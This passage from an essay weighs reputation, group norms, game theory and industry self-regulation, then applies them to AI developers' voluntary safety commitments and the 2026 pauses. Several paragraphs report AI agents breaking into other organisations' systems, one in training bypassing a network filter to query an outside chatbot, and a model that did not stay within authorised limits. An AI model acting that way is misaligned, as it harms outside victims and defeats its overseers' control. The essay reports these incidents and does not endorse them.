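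Fraud and pollution differ in much more than who gets hurt, so comparing them is not a clean test of whether that matters. Different agencies enforce the laws, and investors who discover that a firm's accounts were false learn something about its profits too. In American cases, the news also tends to leak out over several years, which makes it hard to know which piece of news caused which fall in the share price.

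Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, avoided most of these difficulties by using British cases. Until about 2011, the Financial Services Authority (then the UK's financial regulator) and the London Stock Exchange normally did not disclose an investigation before they had established misconduct and set the penalty. Investors therefore learned of the offence and the fine on the same day, and private lawsuits hardly ever followed. Armour, Mayer and Polo examined 341 enforcement announcements from January 2001 to January 2011 and measured how the listed firms' share prices responded.

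The loss of reputation averaged nearly nine times the fine. All of it came from cases in which the firm had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims did not trade with the firm, as with failures to prevent money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Since the cases came from the same country and decade, this is the best evidence that investors react differently to the two kinds of harm.

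Armour and colleagues also found that larger firms suffered a smaller reputational loss. They had suspected this because investors already know more about a large firm and so learn less from any one announcement. The size of the fine made no difference to the reputational loss, so regulators should not expect a larger fine to increase it.

A study of a large sample of corporate lawsuits by Haslem, Hutton and Smith (2017) found smaller reputational losses than earlier work. Armour and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that it included less serious cases, with no regulator or class action involved. This explanation is plausible, but it also means that the famous multiples of seven or nine apply to firms in serious trouble with the authorities rather than to ordinary corporate misconduct.

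In a column for VoxEU, Armour and colleagues conclude that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties than for wrongs against customers and investors. This follows from the theory if the harm and the chance of detection are the same, because *m* in the formula for when law is worth adding is large for a firm that cheats its customers and close to zero for one that harms strangers. Shavell was right that people can punish a firm as if it were a person, but the share prices suggest that they mostly do so when the firm might harm them too.

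### Conscience inside AI companies

If this pattern holds for the companies that develop advanced AI, a company that leaked its customers' data would suffer in the market, while one that took a small risk with the safety of the general public might not. The evidence comes from accounting, finance and pollution, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork. An AI system that harms strangers may also be unreliable for customers, which would give them a selfish reason to leave. But where a danger falls only on outsiders, the company's restraint depends largely on whether its own employees object.

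Employees are in a better position than customers to restrain a large firm. They know things about its systems that outsiders do not, and some of them care about people they will never meet. An employee with a troubled conscience can argue with his managers, refuse a task, resign, or tell the public. But he may suffer for doing any of these, whereas a customer who stops dealing with a dishonest supplier is better off.

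In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Employees must stay for a certain time to keep such shares, and those who leave early normally forfeit the unvested portion. As AI companies' revenue grows, the shares become more valuable, so employees who resign early for reasons of conscience give up more money.

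When someone gives up shares to be free to warn about a danger, the money he loses is also a reason to believe him. Posner and Rasmusen describe an employer who cannot tell steady workers from wild ones but can see who is married. If wild workers dislike marriage enough to stay single, the employer can infer that a married worker is steady, even though marriage makes nobody more productive. Giving up shares can work the same way, because someone who did not believe his own warning would be less likely to pay for the chance to make it. The sacrifice is evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right about the danger.

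One drawback of resignation as a way to enforce a norm is that it removes the employees who feel the most guilt. Suppose 100 employees would feel guilt about a project, spread evenly from 0 to 100, and leaving would be as bad for each of them as 60 units of guilt. The 40 who feel the most guilt leave, and the average among those still employed falls from 50 to 30. If the company can easily replace the 40, the project may become easier to carry out. Resignations put more pressure on a company when the people leaving have rare skills or when many leave together.

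An open letter lets employees object without leaving. In July 2026, AI company employees used one, *Pacing the Frontier*, to voice concern about how fast AI development was moving. An employee who thinks he is the only one worried may keep quiet out of loyalty or fear of looking foolish, but he has less reason to do so once he sees that his colleagues agree. A letter can therefore weaken the loyalty that Shavell thought would compete with conscience. Signing a letter is a smaller sacrifice than resigning, so outsiders learn less from each signature about how strongly the person feels.

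Through the letter and the resignation, people outside the companies learned that some of those who build these systems were worried about them, and Anthropic lost a researcher. It is much harder to show that either one changed a decision about what to train or release. A company that slows down after a protest may be responding to its staff, but it may equally be worried about an accident, a regulator or a large customer, and its managers have reasons to give whichever explanation sounds best. Even if the company carries on, it may have dropped a worse plan after an argument that outsiders never heard about. Distinguishing these possibilities would require internal records of what managers intended before the protest, and a company has no duty to its critics to publish them.

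## When norms between competitors hold

A company's competitors, like its employees, know more about it than the public does. They hire its former staff, sell to the same customers and understand how its products work, so they may notice misconduct that the public would miss. They may also be able to punish misconduct by refusing to deal with the company. Studies of cattle ranchers and diamond dealers show how well this can work and for whom.

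### Ranchers in Shasta County

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, tested a famous example from economics. Ronald Coase had imagined a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops, and argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would end up with the same herd and the same fences whether or not the law made the rancher pay for the damage. Shasta County, in northern California, suited the test because the law varied by district. In "open range", a rancher generally owed nothing if his cattle wandered onto unfenced land, while in "closed range" he had to pay even if he had been careful.

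Residents behaved the same way in both, though bargaining was far from free. Learning the law and going to court wasn't worth it for such small losses, and nearly everyone accepted a norm that owners are responsible for their animals. The victim would phone the owner, who would fetch the animal, apologise and thank the caller. Ranchers sometimes fed a neighbour's stray for months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100, and almost never asked for the money. In most years nobody in the county sued over straying livestock. An adjuster at the company that insured most of the ranchers could not remember a rancher making a claim for such damage in twenty years.

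Neighbours could usually tell when a norm had been broken, because they found the animal in their own fields and often recognised its brand. The victim would first punish the owner with gossip, and if that failed he might drive the cattle somewhere inconvenient or threaten to shoot them. Killing them was a crime, but six landowners told Ellickson that they had made such threats, and he learned of two people who had shot stray cattle.

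These sanctions worked because the neighbours also shared water, repaired fences together and staffed the volunteer fire department, and they expected to keep doing so for years. Each kept a rough mental account of who owed whom. One man who lost $300 to $500 worth of hay to a neighbour's cattle turned down an offer of replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt.

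In *A Hypothesis of Wealth Maximizing Norms* (1989), Ellickson proposed that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximise their members' wealth. A group is close-knit if its members have continuing relationships that give each enough power and information to control the others informally. He limited the hypothesis to "the ordinary run of problems" and counted only the members' own costs and benefits.

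When a member of a community does not care about his standing in it, norms may fail and his neighbours may turn to the law. Ellickson describes a rancher, whom he calls Frank Ellis, who had lived in the county for about ten years and let his cattle graze on other people's land. Gossip did not bother him, so his neighbours complained to the cattlemen's association, whose opinion they thought a large rancher would value. He was indifferent to that too. One neighbour eventually sued him and settled for $300 in damages and $100 in legal fees. The same neighbour led an unsuccessful campaign to have the county close the range, and a county supervisor threatened to support it unless Ellis built three miles of fence.

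Motorists were outside the group. A driver who hits a cow may be a stranger who has no other dealings with its owner, so he cannot retaliate as a neighbour would. The county rarely prosecuted owners of stray cattle, and only when the animals endangered traffic. In his later book, *Order Without Law*, Ellickson found that people were more likely to use formal legal processes after such collisions, which involved strangers, insurers and sometimes large sums.

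Norms that work for a group's current members can also leave future members worse off. Ellickson's 1989 article draws its evidence from whalers, who needed rules about who owned a whale that two ships had pursued. Their customs helped keep the peace between crews but did not stop them from severely depleting the bowhead and sperm whales that later whalers would depend on.

### Diamond dealers

Diamond dealers are more obviously competitors than ranchers are, and they have much more money at stake. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had 2,000 members. A handshake and the words "mazel u'broche" make a binding deal. The buyer often takes the stones at once and promises to pay in thirty or sixty days. If the buyer defaults, a lawsuit could take up to three years, and the court would probably not compensate the seller for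 business he lost while he was short of cash.

The dealers keep watch on one another on the club's trading floor and through brokers, who know many traders' reputations. A member with a complaint must take it to the club's arbitrators, who are elected members. They may award any damages they think right, and they keep the case secret if the loser pays promptly. If the loser has not paid within ten working days, the club posts his photograph on its wall and informs the other exchanges in its twenty-member world federation, which can put him out of business almost at once. Members brought about 150 disputes a year, of which only 30 to 40 went to judgment.

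The photograph works as an informational sanction because other dealers, to protect themselves, then refuse to trade with the person it shows. An elderly Israeli dealer told Bernstein that when he entered the business, no decent person would have considered being dishonest, but that people were now honest because it was profitable. In McAdams and Rasmusen's terms, a norm was turning into a convention, and dealers who are honest only for profit will stop when honesty becomes unprofitable.

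The system can also work against people outside the trade. Bernstein notes that secrecy keeps out potential competitors and helps ward off government regulation. In the early 1980s the club expelled Martin Rapaport, officially for insulting the industry's ethics in the press but really, she says, for publishing a price list. Such lists gave retailers a better idea of what wholesalers and manufacturers had paid for their stones, which reduced the manufacturers' margins. The expulsion failed because Rapaport had not cheated anybody, so dealers had no selfish reason to avoid him. He sued, the club readmitted him, and his list became a fixture of the trade.

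Outside creditors can also do worse than insiders. When the Israeli firm Zvi Gal Diamonds went bankrupt, its debts to other traders were quickly worked out, while Bank Leumi had to go through the courts, according to the diamond trade news service IDEX Online. Civilians in Angola and Sierra Leone, where rebels used diamonds to fund wars in the 1990s, had even less influence over the dealers. A trader could be scrupulous about his debts without asking where a stone came from. Richman reports in *Ethnic Networks, Extralegal Certainty, and Globalisation* that consumers' demands for political oversight eventually brought scrutiny to these secretive networks.

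It is unclear how far either group shows that norms can replace law. Richman, in *Norms and Law*, criticises scholars for confusing two mechanisms, settling informally because both sides know what a court would do and relying on devices such as organised shunning. Bernstein shows that the diamond trade depended mostly on the second, because dealers rarely asked New York courts to enforce arbitration awards, though the courts would have done so. But after the Rapaport affair, the club began to obtain a court order before expelling anyone. Richman, in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, finds that the merchants have since lost trust in each other and confidence in their arbitration.

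### How large a prize cooperation can survive

Game theory gives a condition under which cooperation between competitors lasts. Suppose two firms decide every year whether to follow a costly safety rule. If both follow it, each earns the reward, *R*. A firm that breaks it while the other complies earns the temptation, *T*, which is larger than *R*. The other firm then stops complying too, and from the next year on each earns the punishment, *P*, which is smaller than *R*.

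Let *δ* be the weight that a firm puts on next year's earnings relative to this year's. It is lower if the firm is impatient or thinks that there may be no next year. Keeping the rule for ever is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Breaking it is worth *T* now and *P* in every later year. Cooperation can last if

$$\frac{R}{1-\delta} \ge T + \frac{\delta P}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad \delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}$$

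Suppose *R* is 6 and *P* is 2. If *T* is 10, a firm that breaks the rule gains 4 this year and loses 4 in every later year, so it will comply if its weight on the future is at least 0.5. If *T* is 30, it gains 24 this year and still loses only 4 in each later year, so it needs a weight of at least 24/28, or about 0.86. A firm that discounts the future at 5 percent a year and sees a 10 percent chance that this year is the last has almost exactly this weight. If it thinks the chance is 20 percent, its weight falls to 0.76 and it will break the rule.

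Bernstein uses a similar condition from the economist Robert Sugden to explain why dealers pay their debts. If each dealer gains *b* when the other keeps his word and gives up *c* by keeping his own, the chance that they will deal again must exceed *c*/*b*. Her article gives the fraction as *b*/*c*, which cannot be right because *b* is larger than *c* and no probability exceeds 1. She also recognizes that the arrangement may break down when one breach is worth more than a dealer's reputation, but she thinks this is unlikely in practice because dealers usually sell the largest stones at public auction, partly to reduce the opportunity to cheat. Dealers in one of the best-known examples of private order therefore avoid relying on reputation for their most valuable sales.

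The condition assumes that the other firm discovers the breach within a year. If discovery takes longer, the cheating firm collects *T* each year until then, and firms must give the future more weight for the norm to hold.

| Temptation | Discovery after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 30 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The model also assumes that the firms do not know which round will be the last. If both knew, neither would have anything to lose by breaking the rule in the final year. Expecting this, neither would have a reason to keep it the year before, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year, so they would never cooperate. The diamond arbitrators face a similar problem when they expel a dealer, who may feel he has nothing left to lose and sue the club. They therefore suspend members more often than they expel them.

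With more than two firms, it is harder to punish only the one that cheats. A dealer can refuse to trade with a cheat and keep trading with everyone else. But if ten firms keep a safety rule and one breaks it, a firm that abandons the rule in response also hurts the eight others that complied. Eric Posner, in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms*, warns that repeated games have many possible outcomes, especially with more than two players and imperfect information. A high enough *δ* makes cooperation possible but not certain, since both firms in the two-firm example could just as well break the rule from the first year.

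The payoffs cover only the two firms, so the same condition that lets them keep a safety rule would also let them keep prices high. Law can support the safety rule by reducing the temptation to break it. An expected legal sanction of 20 would lower *T* from 30 to 10, and the required weight from 0.86 back to 0.5.

### Industries that regulate themselves

The American chemical industry tried to restrain its members without such sanctions. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, plant safety and other matters, and required its members to commit to them. In the early years the association did not require independent inspections or expel companies that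 fell short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other chemical firms. They took the toxic emissions that factories had to report to the federal government from 1987 to 1996, weighted them by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Firms that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that an industry can hardly regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because poor performers can join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing little.

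In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for possible differences between members and other firms that emissions data do not reveal, and still found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. Their companion study found that members' plants had substantially fewer accidents, probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on people outside the plant.

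Nuclear power is the most encouraging case. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include engineers from other utilities, inspect and grade every plant. The chief executives see one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits the institute with much of the improvement in safety after the accident. The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry.

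This was easier partly because most utilities then had regional monopolies, so an operator did not lose customers by teaching another how to run a safer plant. It also helped that the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could close a plant. At Peach Bottom, also in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant. INPO then pressed the company to change its leadership, and its top executives left the next year. The NRC had also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO would have achieved alone.

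The threat of law can also encourage self-regulation more generally. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, found that firms cut toxic emissions more in American states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they took as a sign that stricter laws were likely. In their model, firms restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for a law isn't worthwhile for anyone. The threat therefore does good, but it may produce less protection than the law would have.

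Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied factories covered by the federal Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Factories that had committed to policing themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators monitored them and their competitors heavily. They were less likely to if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Regulators chose whom to inspect and threaten, so some of these differences may reflect which firms they chose. Still, the findings suggest that a voluntary code needs to be backed by regular inspection, and that companies that sign one under threat may not follow it.

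### AI developers as a close-knit group

The companies that train the most capable AI models have some of the features that helped norms hold among ranchers and nuclear operators. There are few of them, and they watch each other closely. They test rivals' models on the day of release, and researchers who change companies bring knowledge of how their former employers work. The companies also share a reputation to some extent, since a disaster caused by one company's system could lead to strict laws for all of them.

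AI companies have much less power over each other than diamond dealers do. A company can criticise a rival or stop sharing research with it, but has no trading floor from which to exclude it. Only the rival's customers, investors and chip suppliers could do comparable damage, and they make money from dealing with it. Competitors who organised a boycott, or agreed to slow down together, might also face an antitrust suit. The Federal Trade Commission investigated the diamond club after the club tried to drive out Rapaport.

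The prize is also much larger. A company that skips a safety test and releases a better model months earlier may win customers, investment and the best researchers. If its managers believe that a big enough lead would be permanent, they will also see the race for that lead as the final round, because rivals could not punish them afterwards. That belief both raises *T* and lowers *δ*. Utilities with regional monopolies had no comparable reason to race.

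Rivals can examine a released model, but they cannot easily tell which tests its developer left out, how it trained the model or what it does with unreleased systems. A company that quietly breaks a shared rule may therefore keep the advantage for some time. Public pledges and pauses do not solve this problem unless somebody can check what the company does in private. Outside inspectors with access to unreleased models could find violations sooner, as INPO's teams do when they visit nuclear plants.

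Most people an AI system might harm are outside the group of competing developers. When a cow ate a rancher's hay, the rancher knew who owned the cow and could punish him. Someone injured by an AI system may have no dealings with any developer, and the developer's competitors may have lost nothing. Developers could easily maintain norms against stealing one another's models while neglecting dangers to the public. The nuclear operators took public safety more seriously because an accident at any plant could have ruined them all. AI developers would have a similar reason only if they expected the public to hold the whole industry responsible, and a regulator with the power to stop them would most reliably create that expectation.

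## What AI developers' voluntary commitments have achieved

AI developers have tried to create norms for themselves by making public promises. Since 2023, most of the largest have promised to test their models for dangers, protect them from theft and withhold any they cannot make safe. These commitments were voluntary, although California has since made developers' published safety policies enforceable. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and finds that voluntary commitments have the weakest design, yet actually govern the most capable systems.

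When a company breaks a public promise, its employees, its customers and officials learn that its word is unreliable, and some may act on that. But they can do so only if the promise is precise enough to break and outsiders can tell when the company has broken it.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming) and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need to run it.

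*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 judgments, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest at 13.

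| Commitment | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither received full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported what their models could do |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing it with government |
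| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company received credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The last row has two figures because the article gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another.

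Companies scored well on commitments that also served their interests, such as reporting what a model can do, which is also advertising. Low scores are harder to interpret. A company may sensibly refuse to describe how it protects its model weights, because the description would help a thief, so a zero on that commitment may reflect secrecy rather than neglect. Secrecy does not justify a low score on rewards for outsiders who report problems, because outsiders must know about a reward to claim it.

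Wang and colleagues could see only what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required disclosure. A company that kept its other commitments without disclosing it could therefore score badly. Some of the scoring was also generous. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

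A bigger problem is that the scores do not show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade association for safety, averaged 74 percent, against 41 percent for the other ten companies. Forum members earned credit on one of the 30 indicators largely because of their membership, but that can explain only about 3 points of the difference. This looks like the opposite of Responsible Care, whose members polluted more than other chemical firms. But King and Lenox followed those firms over ten years, whereas Wang and colleagues had scores for a single date. The Forum's members are also among the largest developers, which might have done more testing than the others anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did to keep a promise, perhaps six months after making it, so that outsiders can judge whether their conduct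 has changed.

### The Seoul frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Four others joined them later. A framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set, according to AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They could change their approach later but had to give their reasons in public.

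Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the summit. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists the companies that have published frameworks. In March 2025, soon after the deadline, METR counted ten finished frameworks and a draft from xAI. Nvidia published its framework later, and xAI replaced its draft in August 2025.

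*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty signatories have not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones and the French developer Mistral. IBM summarised its existing practices instead, and Samsung published a framework that covers only AI on its devices. The commitments carried no penalty for missing the deadline.

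Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

The study judged a new industry by the standards of older ones. Even so, a company that copied the best existing framework on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so much of the shortfall probably reflects choice rather than ignorance. The largest gap was in governance, where developers can borrow most from other industries. Like the White House study, this one graded documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its documents suggest.

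The most important promise, to stop if a model is too dangerous, is also among the vaguest. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept, and most wrote that they "may consider" a pause or would pause "as appropriate". OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. An outsider would therefore find it hard to show that any of these companies had broken the promise.

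### How companies loosened their promises

Some companies later weakened their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two of them. In February 2025 xAI promised to have outside experts test its safeguards, but in August it said only that it might give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at roughly doubling the pace of AI research compared with 2020 to 2024, but removed the number and the dates in its third version. Neither company clearly justified the changes, which is hard to reconcile with the promise at Seoul to explain them.

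Anthropic made a larger change and explained it at length. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The new version separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

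The gap between what Anthropic recommends to all developers and what it commits to doing is clearest for a model that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong case that even a team backed by a powerful state could not use or steal such a model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do ambitious security research, keep detailed logs of its development work, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It has thus committed itself to effort and disclosure, but it now only recommends that developers show the result is safe.

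Anthropic said it dropped its promise to pause because of a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported.

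Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Critics still thought the change mattered. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company no longer had to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first. METR's policy director, whom Zhang and colleagues quote, feared that without clear thresholds the danger could grow gradually and nobody would react in time.

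Anthropic is right that pausing alone may achieve little if rivals soon catch up. But that also means the original promise could have done little, since the company would give it up when keeping it would hurt the company most. A conditional promise may last longer. Anthropic kept a set of commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix on them. Like any norm between competitors, these commitments depend on developers being able to check what the others do. Anthropic concluded that the best solution was probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers, possibly through national regulation.

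OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI reasons that its own safeguards can then do less to reduce the overall danger. It must first confirm that the rival has done this and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

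Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10 and OpenAI's are rated 8. If a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4, and if the rival then dropped to 1, OpenAI could drop to 2. If two companies both followed this rule, neither would start such a decline, because each would have to stay above the other. But one careless company could start it, and the rule would then let careful companies lower their safeguards almost as far. Google DeepMind's third framework also lets the company justify a release by showing that the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models.

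### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and both stopped some of their work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), for two weeks the company halted some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

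In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training had bypassed a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced another pause, covering all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

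These decisions slowed the companies in a race where speed matters a great deal, so something restrained them. At Anthropic it cannot have been the old promise to pause, because the company had dropped it in February. OpenAI's framework still required safeguards during the development of its most dangerous models, and Reuters reported in August that OpenAI had paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. The written commitment may have influenced OpenAI's decision.

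Conscience is the best explanation for a pause when nobody outside the company knew about the danger. OpenAI's first pause is a poor example, because Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the break-ins. The September pause looks more like conscience if OpenAI paused because an agent had questioned a chatbot, which apparently injured no one. But the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government sites, which would have given OpenAI more reason to worry about how officials would react.

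Fear of liability is also a plausible explanation. The companies that the models broke into are identifiable victims who could sue, unlike members of the public who face only a greater risk. OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering selling shares to the public. Basu reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in a leaked prospectus, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its own offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence. Both the warning and the delay could reflect legal caution as easily as concern about safety.

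Liability can also discourage restraint. The law firm Crowell & Moring's briefing *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over AI companies' alleged coordination to "pace" development. The risk of such suits gives companies a reason to pause alone rather than by agreement.

OpenAI's interest in keeping customers is enough to explain why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that exceeds its instructions may do so on a customer's own computers. That interest does not explain why OpenAI reserved the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers when it released the model in September. Some customers would probably have paid for those capabilities, and most of the danger fell on people who were not customers.

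The companies also had a selfish reason to pause, regardless of what anyone else thought. An agent that can escape a test environment may damage its developer's own systems, just as an explosion can damage a chemical company's own plant. A developer that pauses to repair its defences against such an agent may be responding to an automatic sanction rather than a moral one.

Fear of federal legislation could also explain the pauses, since Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that the threat of law can make firms restrain themselves. If so, the companies should have become less cautious after 29 September, when President Trump endorsed what he called their "self-policing". Checking whether they did would be a useful but imperfect test because, as Crowell & Moring report, Congress was still considering a safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, and federal agencies, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs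 were investigating AI companies more aggressively.

Comparing companies would help separate these explanations. New legislation would affect the whole industry, so fear of it should make developers pause even if their own models have caused no trouble. Guilt over a particular injury, or fear of being sued for it, should mainly affect the companies responsible. In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, while implying that the whole industry need not slow down. One delay is weak evidence of industry-wide pressure, and Meta may simply have found a fault in its model.

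The conditions for restarting would be better evidence of OpenAI's motives. If the company wrote down which tests its safeguards had to pass and resumed only after they passed, it was probably trying to remove a danger. If it resumed before finishing the tests because a rival had released a new model, it was more worried about falling behind than about safety. An auditor with access to dated records could determine which had happened.

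Even if conscience motivated the summer pauses, pausing was fairly easy. The pauses lasted only weeks and followed public embarrassment, and the two leading rivals were both slowing down. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of lifting the hold on its largest training run. The pauses don't show whether a developer would stop for a year while its competitors carried on. Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer promise to do that.

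### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the accord sets out four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, during training and in use, for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for attempts to gain unintended access to other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. An independent external auditor will also assess the controls, and an independent board committee will receive reports from the team and the auditor.

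The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. It suggests only that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". Trump called it "morally binding", which is accurate in that a company that ignores it faces only disapproval. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as finished.

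The companies agreed on dates when they met administration officials on 3 December. CNA (2026) reported that by 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce a process for implementing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for the controls in place, and they "will aim" to have the board committees meet to review compliance.

These promises are easier to check than those of 2023, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. Unlike in 2023, there is also a baseline. When Stelling and colleagues graded the published frameworks, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all scored 10 percent or less for having a board committee that oversees risk, while OpenAI scored 90 percent. If the four low-scoring companies have working committees in February, there will be better evidence that the Accord changed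 something than there ever was for the White House commitments. A committee at OpenAI would be little evidence of change, because its score was already high.

The auditors will be less independent than INPO's nuclear inspection teams, which rival utilities help to staff. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. These meetings could eventually produce something closer to INPO, but Crowell & Moring warn that they may raise antitrust concerns.

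The timetable also leaves the first reviewers with little to examine. The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, and the board committees may meet to review compliance on the same day those standards take effect.

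## Do the two conditions hold for AI developers?

Applying Shavell's two conditions to AI developers requires estimates of private gain and social harm. The relevant gain is the extra money a company makes by skipping a precaution or releasing a model sooner, which is harder to estimate than its total revenue. The harm is even harder to estimate, because most of the harm people fear has not happened.

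### What AI companies earn

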